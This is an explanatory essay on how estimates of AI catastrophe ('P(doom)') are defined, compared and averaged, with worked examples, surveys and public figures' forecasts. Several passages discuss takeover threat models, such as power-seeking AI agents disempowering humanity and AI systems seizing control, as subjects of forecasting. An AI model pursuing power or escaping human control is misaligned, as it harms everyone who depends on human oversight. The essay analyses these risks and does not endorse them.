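# Stating the Probability of AI Catastrophe Against a Named Comparison World

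## What a probability of AI catastrophe has to specify

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Forecasting institutes, university survey teams and individual researchers ask AI experts, the general public and superforecasters for this probability. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. Anyone deciding whether to build, slow or stop advanced AI needs to know the net change in risk from that choice, because removing one danger can increase another.

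Two people can give the same probability of AI catastrophe and mean different things. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both say "8%". Ruth means that, on the world's present course, there is an 8% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity before 2100. Daniel means that if someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), there is an 8% chance that humanity dies out in the following fifty years, from any cause. Daniel's figure therefore includes extinction from a nuclear war or pandemic that AI played no part in, while Ruth's covers only deaths that AI causes. Ruth also allows for the possibility that nobody builds AGI, which Daniel sets aside. If Daniel also thinks that the chance of extinction over the same fifty years would be 12% without AGI, he has a reason to want AGI built, whereas Ruth may want it stopped.

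A complete statement gives the event, a rule for deciding cause, a horizon (the date by which the event must happen to count), the conditions the forecaster assumes, and a comparison world, meaning the alternative course of events the risk is measured against. In full, Ruth's estimate might be that if governments and companies carry on as they are, there is an 8% probability that more than 10% of the people alive die because of AI within a five-year period before 2100. "Because of AI" here means that the deaths would not have happened without AI systems built after 2026. If the leading countries instead stop training more capable models from 2027 to 2047, the probability is 1%. In conversation, people leave out most of these details.

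### Event, cause and horizon

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several meanings people give the term, including that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it kills us within 80 to 200 years, and that we die shortly after AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives, if it does. King adds that many people also use the term for nuclear war and climate change. A reader of the post described two people whose estimates differ only because they define doom differently. Alice's P(doom) is 90% and Bob's is 5%, but both think that humans will very likely lose control of their future and that AI is unlikely to kill everyone. Their estimates differ because only Alice counts the loss of control as doom.

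Technical terms only partly solve this problem. "Existential catastrophe" usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sets out several competing ways to define that loss precisely, some based on lost value and one on lost potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. It also gives a separate probability branch to a gradual loss of power with no accompanying disaster, an outcome that forecasters would miss if they counted only deaths.

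Forecasting projects use narrower definitions because they need outcomes they can score. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) counted only extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. An AI takeover that left a billion people alive in a rich economy would not qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) instead defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. The invented examples below use this second definition.

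A forecast also needs a rule for deciding whether AI caused a catastrophe, since few disasters would have AI as their only cause. Rosenberg and colleagues count AI as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers, chosen in advance, believe the catastrophe would not have occurred without AI developments after 2022. A pandemic would count, for example, if terrorists designed the pathogen with a chatbot's help and the panel thought they would have failed without that help.

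Clarke, Carlier and Schuett used a much wider rule in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that if nobody has built AGI by 2050 and a nuclear war destroys civilisation that year, the war counts as "due to AI" if a well-behaved AGI would have prevented it. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett replied that they did intend to include such cases, but conceded that they could not tell whether respondents had read the question that way. This probably did little harm to the survey, because it asked researchers to assume an AI catastrophe had happened and to say which kind it was. But the rule is unsuitable for comparing a world with AGI to a world without it, because it attributes to AI the disasters that result from not having AGI.

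The time horizon can matter as much as either. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, the worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. Both the event and the deadline changed, so it is unclear how much of the convergence each explains. But the worried group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs fairly evenly over the millennium, which suggests that the longer horizon explains much of the convergence.

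### The comparison worlds in use

Four alternatives come up again and again, and they suit different questions.

The most sweeping comparison world is one in which nobody ever builds AGI. This is the right comparison for asking whether humanity would be safer without the technology. Today's AI systems would presumably still exist in that world, along with whatever harm people can do with them. The rest of the world would also keep changing. As Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the choice is between risky paths, with no risk-free baseline.

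Comparing against a pause addresses a more practical question, whether stopping for a while would help. A pause has a start date, a length and a list of participants, and it usually ends, after which AGI may still arrive. If the pause runs to 2047 but the forecast stops at 2040, the pause would seem very effective only because the dangerous years fall after the forecast ends. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, describes a tradeoff in which researchers gain time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but humanity spends longer exposed to other dangers without an advanced AI to help with them.

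Slow progress is a third alternative. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a world in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and about one in which, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The difference between the answers is evidence of how dangerous fast progress is, but not of how dangerous AI itself is, because AI keeps developing after 2030 in both worlds.

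The last comparison holds the technology roughly fixed and varies the precautions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about a business-as-usual world, in which organisations and governments keep up their existing practices but add no new AI-specific safeguards, and about a world with "pragmatic mitigations". This is the comparison to use when deciding what safety measures are worth. The other parts of a probability statement can also differ greatly between studies. In this one, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or some intangible harm on a civilisational scale, within five years, so its percentages are not comparable with estimates of the probability that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100.

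An estimate also needs a description of the starting world. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% for this century, in *The Precipice*, already takes into account that humanity will probably work hard on the problem. McAleese points this out and thinks the figure would be far higher without that effort. Ord's 10% is therefore not an estimate of the danger of carrying on carelessly. In a discussion of *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected to the term "p(doom)" because people quote it as though it were a constant of nature, when it depends on what everyone does about AI.

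### AI-caused risk, all-cause risk and the net change

AI-caused risk is the probability of a catastrophe that a stated rule attributes to AI. Background risk is the probability of a catastrophe from other sources, and all-cause risk is the probability of one from any source, including AI. McAleese calls the existential version of all-cause risk "total existential risk". In the discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter proposed asking which AI policy would most reduce existential risk overall, instead of talking about P(doom). That question concerns all-cause risk.

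Call the world under consideration A and the comparison world B. The net change in risk is all-cause risk in A minus all-cause risk in B. If each catastrophe counts under one cause only, all-cause risk is simply AI-caused risk plus background risk, and the net change splits into two parts:

Net change = (AI-caused risk in A − AI-caused risk in B) − (background risk in B − background risk in A)

The first bracket is the extra danger from AI. The second is the danger from everything else that A avoids and B does not. With invented figures, where A is the present course and B is a pause:

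| | Present course | Pause | Pause with higher background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused risk | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Background risk | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| All-cause risk | 11% | 7% | 13% |
| Net change on the present course | | +4 points | −2 points |

Compared with the first pause, the present course has 7 points more AI-caused risk and 3 points less background risk, a net increase of 4 points. Treating the 8% as the risk that AI adds would overstate that increase by a factor of two. It would assume that the pause removes all risk from AI and leaves every other risk unchanged, and neither is true in this example. The 1% AI-caused risk that remains under the pause could come from existing systems, a secret project or work that resumes before the horizon. Background risk could be higher under the pause because of pandemics that better AI would have helped doctors to contain.

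If background risk under the pause is 12%, the present course becomes safer by 2 percentage points, although its AI-caused risk is still eight times as large. The two worlds are equally risky when background risk under the pause is 10%. The AI-caused figures can't show which side of 10% the background risk falls on, so a person can accept a high P(doom) and oppose a pause without contradiction, or accept a low one and support it.

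A total probability of catastrophe must count each catastrophe only once. Suppose a nuclear war starts because an AI-run warning system misreads a flock of birds. If a catastrophe is attributed to any technology without which it would not have happened, this war is both an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one, and a forecaster who counts it in both categories inflates the total. Adding forecasts also inflates the total when two separate catastrophes could both occur. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, the chance of some other catastrophe is 40%, and the two are independent, both occur in 20% of cases, so the chance of at least one is 70% instead of the 90% obtained by adding them. At 8% and 3%, the overlap is only about a quarter of a percentage point.

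Once the double counting is removed, the net change does not depend on where the forecaster draws the line between AI and other causes. If 2 points of accidental nuclear war on the present course are moved from the AI column to the background column, the AI figure falls by a quarter, from 8% to 6%, and the background figure rises from 3% to 5%, though no one's view of the world has changed. The total is still 11%, and the net change against the first pause is still 4 points. Some experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right. Part of that disagreement may well be about how to classify causes.

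A reader of King's post ran into the same difficulty when they asked what single number their toy figures came to. The figures included a 5% chance that AI directly causes an avoidable doom, a 50% chance that humans cause one with or without AI, and a 15% chance that AI averts one. These don't combine into a single number, because the 5% is AI-caused risk, the 50% is background risk, and the 15% is a difference in background risk between worlds, which may or may not already be included in the 50%.

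### Conditional and unconditional figures

Daniel's 8% was a conditional probability, the probability of one event on the assumption that another holds. Turning such a figure into an unconditional one means weighting each possibility by its likelihood. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of AI-caused catastrophe if AGI arrives before the horizon, thinks its arrival 50% likely, and sees no AI-caused risk otherwise:

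(50% × 20%) + (50% × 0%) = 10%

The 10% figure assumes that there is no chance of catastrophe without AGI. If weaker AI could also cause one, and the forecaster puts that at 2% in the world without AGI, the total rises to 11%. Many different views also give 10%. Someone who is certain AGI will come and thinks it 10% likely to end in catastrophe gets the same unconditional figure, but disagrees with the first forecaster about both how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum therefore suggested that people report the chance of AGI and the chance of doom given AGI separately.

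Rosenberg and colleagues give a worked example in which the probability of catastrophe stays above zero whichever way a question is answered. A worried forecaster puts existential catastrophe at 25% overall and considers a question about the near future with a 20% chance of a "yes". The forecaster would drop to 6.2% after a "yes" and rise to 29.7% after a "no". For the forecaster's beliefs to be consistent, the weighted sum of these two probabilities must equal the original 25%, and it does (20% of 6.2% plus 80% of 29.7%).

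Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the risk by 2070 into a longer chain of premises, each conditional on those before it. In one short version, the premises are that building capable AI agents becomes possible and affordable, that safe agents prove much harder to build than agents that seek power over people but still look attractive to deploy, and that the deployed power-seeking agents disempower humanity. Multiplying the probabilities gives an unconditional figure of about 5%. This figure covers only part of the risk from AI, because it leaves out scenarios that do not centre on power-seeking AI, such as AI that empowers the wrong humans.

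An unconditional figure also averages over policies. Ruth's 8% was conditional on the present course. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance of the pause, with its 1% risk, her answer to "What is your P(doom)?" should be 6.25%. She can give either number if she states its conditions. Bringing about the pause would not necessarily lower the risk by 7 points, since a conditional probability need not reflect what the condition would cause.

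### Points and ratios

The difference in risk between two worlds can be stated as a ratio or in percentage points, and the two can leave very different impressions. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. By 2100 the figures were 2% and 10%. Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by 12.5 for 2030 and by 5 for 2100, but the increase is only 0.92 percentage points for 2030, compared with 8 for 2100.

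Percentage points are the better unit for weighing a decision. With about eight billion people alive, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of them kills at least 800 million, so each percentage point of probability adds at least eight million expected deaths, whatever the starting level. The number of deaths a ratio represents depends on the starting level, and a ratio of AI-caused risks can be badly misleading about all-cause risk. On the present course, AI-caused risk is eight times as high as in the first invented pause, but all-cause risk is only about 1.6 times as high. Ratios are still useful when people agree on how many times riskier one world is than another but disagree on the level of risk, or when the probabilities are so small that the difference in points is close to zero.

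A 1% reduction in risk can mean a drop of one percentage point or a drop of 1% of the current risk. McAleese starts from a 50% existential risk from AI and estimates that each year of alignment research lowers it by about 1%. McAleese means one percentage point, since on that estimate the problem takes about fifty years to solve. If each year instead removed 1% of the remaining risk, the risk would still be about 30% after fifty years.

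## Published P(doom) figures and the errors in averaging them

P(doom) figures reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that the resignation post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Axios listed this estimate alongside 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

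Public lists contain many more figures. One online list edited by volunteers had 39 names by late 2026, with estimates from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to up to 99.999999% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It includes the heads of AI companies, two technology journalists and a live streamer. PauseAI, a group campaigning for a pause in AI development, maintains a *List of p(doom) values* that ranks people's estimates alongside dangers such as Russian roulette and a year of weekly BASE jumping. PauseAI warns that people define doom differently and often leave out the time horizon, but a single ranking still makes it easy to compare the figures or average them.

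### What the speakers said

The original statements include some of the details missing from the lists. In the table below, the entries for Toby Ord and the alignment researcher Nate Soares come from a collection of estimates compiled by the research group AI Impacts. Amodei's comes from an interview in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition | Comparison world |
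|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | the next decade | not stated | not stated |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | 10% | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | not stated | not stated |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | 20% | humanity does not survive in charge of its future | not stated | something smarter than humans is created this century | not stated |
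| Nate Soares, 2021 | 77% | existential catastrophe from advanced AI that plans and strategises | 2070 | not stated | not stated |
| Holden Karnofsky, 2022 | 10–90% | AI takes over | not stated | transformative AI arrives very soon | not stated |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | ten years after powerful AI | powerful AI is built | not stated |
| The founder of 15.ai, 2026 | below 1% | humans are extinct because of AI | 2100 | not stated, but expects people to keep intervening | not stated |

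None of the eight speakers names a comparison world, so none gives the risk that AI adds. The least famous of them, a software engineer who runs a speech-synthesis website, gave the most complete entry.

Amodei's figure of 25% is the vaguest. When asked for his P(doom), he said he hated the term and gave a 75% chance of things going "really, really well". The two figures leave no room for anything in between, so he was probably splitting good outcomes from bad ones very roughly. In July 2023, he had put the chance that this "will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%" (Fortune, 2023). He may have grown more worried over the next two years, or he may have had a different outcome in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) nevertheless defined P(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and applied that definition to both Amodei's and Musk's figures.

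Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used the 10–90% range to criticize overconfidence, not to give his own forecast. Discussing a scenario in which transformative AI arrives very soon, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover below 10% or above 90%. The volunteer-edited list shows the range as his P(doom), while Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists him at 50% "on a somewhat related question".

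Dates can also be wrong. The volunteers' list gives 5–50% for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and dates it to May 2025. The cited source is a written interview from May 2011, which an editor retrieved in May 2025.

### Christiano's several figures

Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. On 3 May 2023, Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) reported his estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI takes over with many or most humans dead. A newspaper headline the same day gave his chance of "doom" as 50%. Six days earlier, after people misread some numbers he gave on a podcast, Christiano had tried to prevent this kind of confusion by publishing a post that answered several versions of the question separately.

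| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| of which: by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| of which: later, by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| of which: because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| of which: for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

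"Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete. In a takeover, AI systems govern the world but don't share people's values or care much about helping them. These estimates imply that people would often survive a takeover.

The 46% is the sum of three mutually exclusive outcomes: 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other ways to ruin the future, such as a permanent dystopia. The 22% for takeover and the 20% for mass death both include the 11% chance of a takeover in which most people die. The chance of takeover or mass death is therefore 31%, not the 42% you get by adding the two figures.

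Someone compiling a list of P(doom) figures could defend 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% as Christiano's. The 46% figure also includes disasters that he would not call "from AI", in which AI speeds up change so much that something else kills people soon afterwards.

All of these figures assume that people make realistic efforts to avoid disaster. In the discussion under the post, Christiano estimated that the chance of takeover by human-built AI would be about 50% if people made no effort to avoid it, compared with his 15%. The 35-point gap is an estimate of how much precautions reduce the risk relative to a comparison world without them, though he doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent world. He also asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next.

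### Errors in combining figures

When one person gives a conditional figure and another an unconditional one, the figures can differ more than their beliefs do. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, conditional on someone creating superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave 20% in 2023, based partly on a 50% chance that AI reaches human level within a decade. The average of the two is 35%. But if all of Bengio's risk falls in the half of cases where AI reaches human level in that time, his conditional figure is 40% (20% divided by 50%), and he and Irving differ by 10 points instead of 30. This comparison is still rough, because human-level AI is a lower bar than superintelligence.

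P(doom) figures also depend on which policies the forecaster expects. PauseAI's list includes a note that the 60% its founder, Joep Meindertsma, assigns to outcomes other than doom "consists largely of 'we can pause'", which leaves 40% for doom. Suppose 50 of those 60 points are worlds with a pause, and doom happens only in worlds without one. His estimate of the risk without a pause would then be 80%, because 40 of the remaining 50 points end in doom. An average that uses his 40% therefore combines his estimate of that risk with his estimate of the chance that the pause he campaigns for will happen.

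Time horizons can differ by a factor of ten. Hubinger and Ord both give 10%, but Hubinger's estimate covers a decade and Ord's a century. At a constant yearly risk, Ord's figure comes to about 1% per decade, while Hubinger's grows to about 54% by 2100 (1 minus 0.9 to the power of 7.4). Few people who worry about superintelligence expect a constant risk, since they think most of the danger comes around the time it arrives. These conversions therefore only show how far apart two identical percentages can be. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* turns several estimates into yearly risks but leaves out a 10% figure from a survey of AI researchers, which can't be converted because the survey set no date.

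Writers can misreport a forecast's time horizon even when it is stated. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then paraphrases him as giving AI a greater than 10% chance of destroying humanity "by 2030". At a constant rate, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. The error may come from Coxon, who wrote that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" (reported in TechSpot, 2026).

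Mixing estimates of extinction with estimates of broader kinds of doom can make people who disagree appear to agree. In 2025, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a P(doom) of about 12% and a chance of at least 9% that humanity is extinct by 2050. A reader of Christiano's post compared this with their own figures of 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. The two nearly agree about extinction, but the reader's P(doom) is five times Buterin's. Averaging Buterin's 12% for doom with the reader's 10% for extinction would give 11% and hide that difference.

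News coverage can present probabilities of even more dissimilar events side by side. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, includes a chart in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030 as high as 21.5%. The same article reports a similar P(doom) for Musk, around 20%. The chart uses data from Saeri and colleagues, who count a million deaths as enough for a catastrophe, while extinction would kill about eight thousand times as many people.

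Turning a range or lower bound into a single number loses information. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the "greater than" sign from Hubinger's figure, and its summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in his post. Shendruk lists five people: Sam Altman of OpenAI at above 0%, Amodei at 10–25%, Musk at 10–30%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety at above 80%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at above 95%. Their average is 39% using the bottom of each range and 71% using the top. Altman's figure accounts for much of that gap because "above 0%" allows almost any probability.

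A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that readers given a range tend to anchor on its lowest number rather than its middle. The commenter's example was the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence at 1% to 10%, although the commenter believed most specialists put it above 10%.

Averaging also gives too much weight to an argument that several people share. Suppose four people read the same book, find it convincing and say 30%, while a fifth works through the problem alone and says 2%. The plain average is 24.4%, but counting the book once gives 16%. Real cases are harder to untangle because people also adjust towards one another. In June 2024, Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% as his estimate after taking other people's views into account. Averaging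 the lower figure with his colleagues' estimates counts the colleagues twice, and quoting it as his independent judgement understates how worried he is.

The people who state a P(doom) in public are also an unusual group. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 200 put the risk at 30% and 800 put it at 1%, so the average is 6.8%. If half of the worried researchers speak publicly but only one in twenty of the others do, a list of public estimates will contain 100 entries at 30% and 40 at 1%, with an average of 21.7%. Sceptics seem less willing to give numbers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called extinction "pretty unlikely" without giving a percentage, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to such forecasts altogether. Selection could also lower the average if employees of AI companies keep high estimates to themselves.

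Finally, people often treat the risk that AI causes as the risk that AI adds. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and columnist Tim Harford reports forecasts made by AI systems in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. They put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity by 2050 at less than 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5%. If the AI figure is 5% and each catastrophe is counted under one cause, the risk from other causes is 3.5%. AI then adds 5 points only if the risk from other causes would also be 3.5% in a world without AI. If it would be 10% in that world, AI lowers the total risk by 1.5 points.

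### Three ways to pool forecasts

Suppose five forecasters answer exactly the same question and say 0.1%, 1%, 4%, 20% and 90%. Three common ways to combine their answers are the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. The mean is the sum divided by five, and the median is the middle answer. The geometric mean of odds uses the odds for each probability p, which are p/(1 − p), or about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0417, 0.25 and 9 here. The fifth root of their product is 0.062, which corresponds to a probability of 5.9%.

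| | The five forecasts | Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | Highest rises from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.0% | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| Median | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.9% | 2.4% | 9.2% |

The mean is the right answer for someone who thinks that exactly one of the five forecasters has the correct picture of the world but has no idea which. If every forecaster's figures for takeover and for other disasters add up to their total, the means do too. However, a single very high forecast can dominate the mean in a way that a very low one can't, because no forecast can go below zero. The 90% forecast contributes 18 of the 23 percentage points, and without it the mean falls to 6.3%.

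The median limits the effect of typing errors, jokes and fanatics because it doesn't depend on how extreme the other answers are. Suppose five forecasters have a median of 4%, and the two highest answers are 20% and 90%. If the 20% forecaster moved to 90%, two of the five would put the chance of disaster at 90%, but the median would still be 4%. The choice between mean and median also matters in practice. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was 14.4% and the median was 5%.

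The geometric mean of odds lets sceptics and pessimists influence the result equally. Moving from 1% to 0.1% changes a forecaster's odds by a factor of about ten, as does moving from 90% to 99%. The method also handles new evidence consistently. If all five forecasters learn something that doubles their odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds double too, whereas averaging their updated probabilities generally gives a different result from updating the original average. But the method is very sensitive to tiny probabilities, and nobody has a track record that separates one chance in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

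This weakness affects the published lists, because compilers sometimes invent the tiny numbers. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* puts the AI researcher Yann LeCun below 0.01%. LeCun himself gave a comparison, saying that AI was less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. If an asteroid has about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so this century, LeCun's figure should be at least a hundred times lower than 0.01%. The second column of the table shows that a hundredfold drop in the lowest forecast cuts the geometric mean by more than half.

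When a group has answered one well-defined question, the mean is the natural choice for estimating expected deaths, and the median for describing a typical opinion. Reporting both is better, because a mean far above the median shows that a few people gave much higher estimates than the rest. No averaging rule gives a meaningful result when the answers are to different questions. If the 0.1% was for extinction by 2030, the 20% assumed superintelligence and the 90% was for any loss of human control, then the combined figures of 23%, 4% and 5.9% do not give the probability of any defined outcome.

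### Whether the numbers are worth having

Shendruk thinks the individual estimates are unfounded, however they are averaged, and calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasts are based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on a century of aviation data, but nobody has any data on extinction by AI. The public therefore has to trust an expert's reputation instead of a method. On this view, pooling many experts' figures only produces another baseless number. Shendruk adds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as fraud with faked videos, and from the companies that profit.

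The point about data is correct, and Scribner quotes Hinton making a similar one, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". This is a reason to distrust the precision of a figure like 14.4% and not to treat Hubinger's estimate as a measurement. The figures can still be informative, because a probability can describe how strongly someone believes that something unprecedented will happen, and people act on such beliefs. If Hubinger really thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that his industry's technology kills everyone within a decade, it is useful to know that even if he is wrong.

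Harford asks what the forecasts are for. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held experts accountable by having them forecast something measurable by a deadline, then waiting to see if they were right. This doesn't work well when the prediction is that everyone will be dead. Without that check, a forecast can serve as small talk, a bid for attention or a way to build a reputation. Harford also argues that even an accurate number may not help. Planners at a mainframe computer company carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but gave little thought to what form it would take. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and game consoles. Harford therefore doubts that a "ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI.

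A bare P(doom) doesn't specify how the disaster would happen or what would prevent it. Christiano's breakdown has this fault to a lesser degree. On his figures, nearly half of the mass deaths he expects come from causes other than takeover, such as war, and work on controlling AI systems would not prevent all of them.

The best reply to both critics is that rough numbers reveal disagreements that words can hide. In a comment on Christiano's post, one reader put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if society did not respond effectively. Christiano gave about 50% for takeover if no one tried to prevent it. Their discussion showed that the two conditions differed slightly, but Christiano still thought the gap reflected a real disagreement, because the reader was confident that the technical problem is hard and he was not. Another reader gave 80–90% for a question Christiano had answered with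 46%, and said they had thought his number was closer to 20% than 50%, so the two disagreed less than the reader had believed. Both exchanges were useful because each number was given for a stated question, and neither required averaging.

Verbal descriptions can hide disagreement about risk, since people with very different estimates can all call it serious. In September 2026, Christiano gave no percentage when he described a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). He also wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. He sounds more worried than in 2023, but "meaningful" could describe 5% or 50%, so his wording doesn't show how far he has moved from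 his earlier 22%.

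## Estimates that assume advanced AI will exist

Surveys avoid many of the problems with collected P(doom) figures because everyone answers the same question. In some surveys of AI researchers, however, respondents must assume that advanced AI will exist. Their answers are conditional probabilities, which don't show how likely they think such AI is or what dangers they expect without it.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

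In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as AI that does most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that "such HLMI will at some point exist" and to divide 100% among five outcomes for its overall long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

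| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 8% |
| All | about 550 | 170 | 18% |

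The overall figure of 18% depends heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, and attendees supplied 115 of the 170 responses. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together averaged about 7%.

Many people at the theory conference doubted that progress in AI would be easy, yet their average estimate for the probability of catastrophe was 18%. These views are compatible because the estimate assumed that HLMI would exist. In the whole sample, nearly 18% said that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI. Suppose one of them thought HLMI was impossible, but would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it existed. The average would include their 30%, although their unconditional probability was zero.

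The word "impact" suggests a comparison with a world without HLMI, but Müller and Bostrom did not describe that world. A respondent who expected a nuclear war without HLMI might have counted preventing that war as an extremely good impact, while one who expected a peaceful century would have had no such benefit to count.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts asked almost the same question of a much larger sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal the year before. The survey went to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. To avoid attracting only people with strong views, AI Impacts kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered $50 for taking part. Only about a tenth of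 respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI.

Their definition of HLMI was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that machines be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". All respondents received a question about the long-run impact of HLMI, again with five outcomes whose probabilities added up to 100%. Nearly all also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", labelled "catastrophe" in the table.

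| Event | Told to assume HLMI? | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI's impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | yes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| "future AI advances" cause catastrophe | no | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes catastrophe | no | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" cause catastrophe "within the next 100 years" | no | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

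Only the impact question required respondents to assume HLMI, and it produced the lowest mean. This is odd because anyone who thinks AI must reach human level before it can cause extinction should give a higher probability after assuming that it will, or the same probability if they were already certain. The answer format may explain the difference, since people who must divide 100% among five outcomes may give less to the worst one than people asked about it alone. Some may also have counted severe disempowerment as only "on balance bad". The gap between 9% and 16.2% therefore can't be used to infer how likely respondents thought HLMI was.

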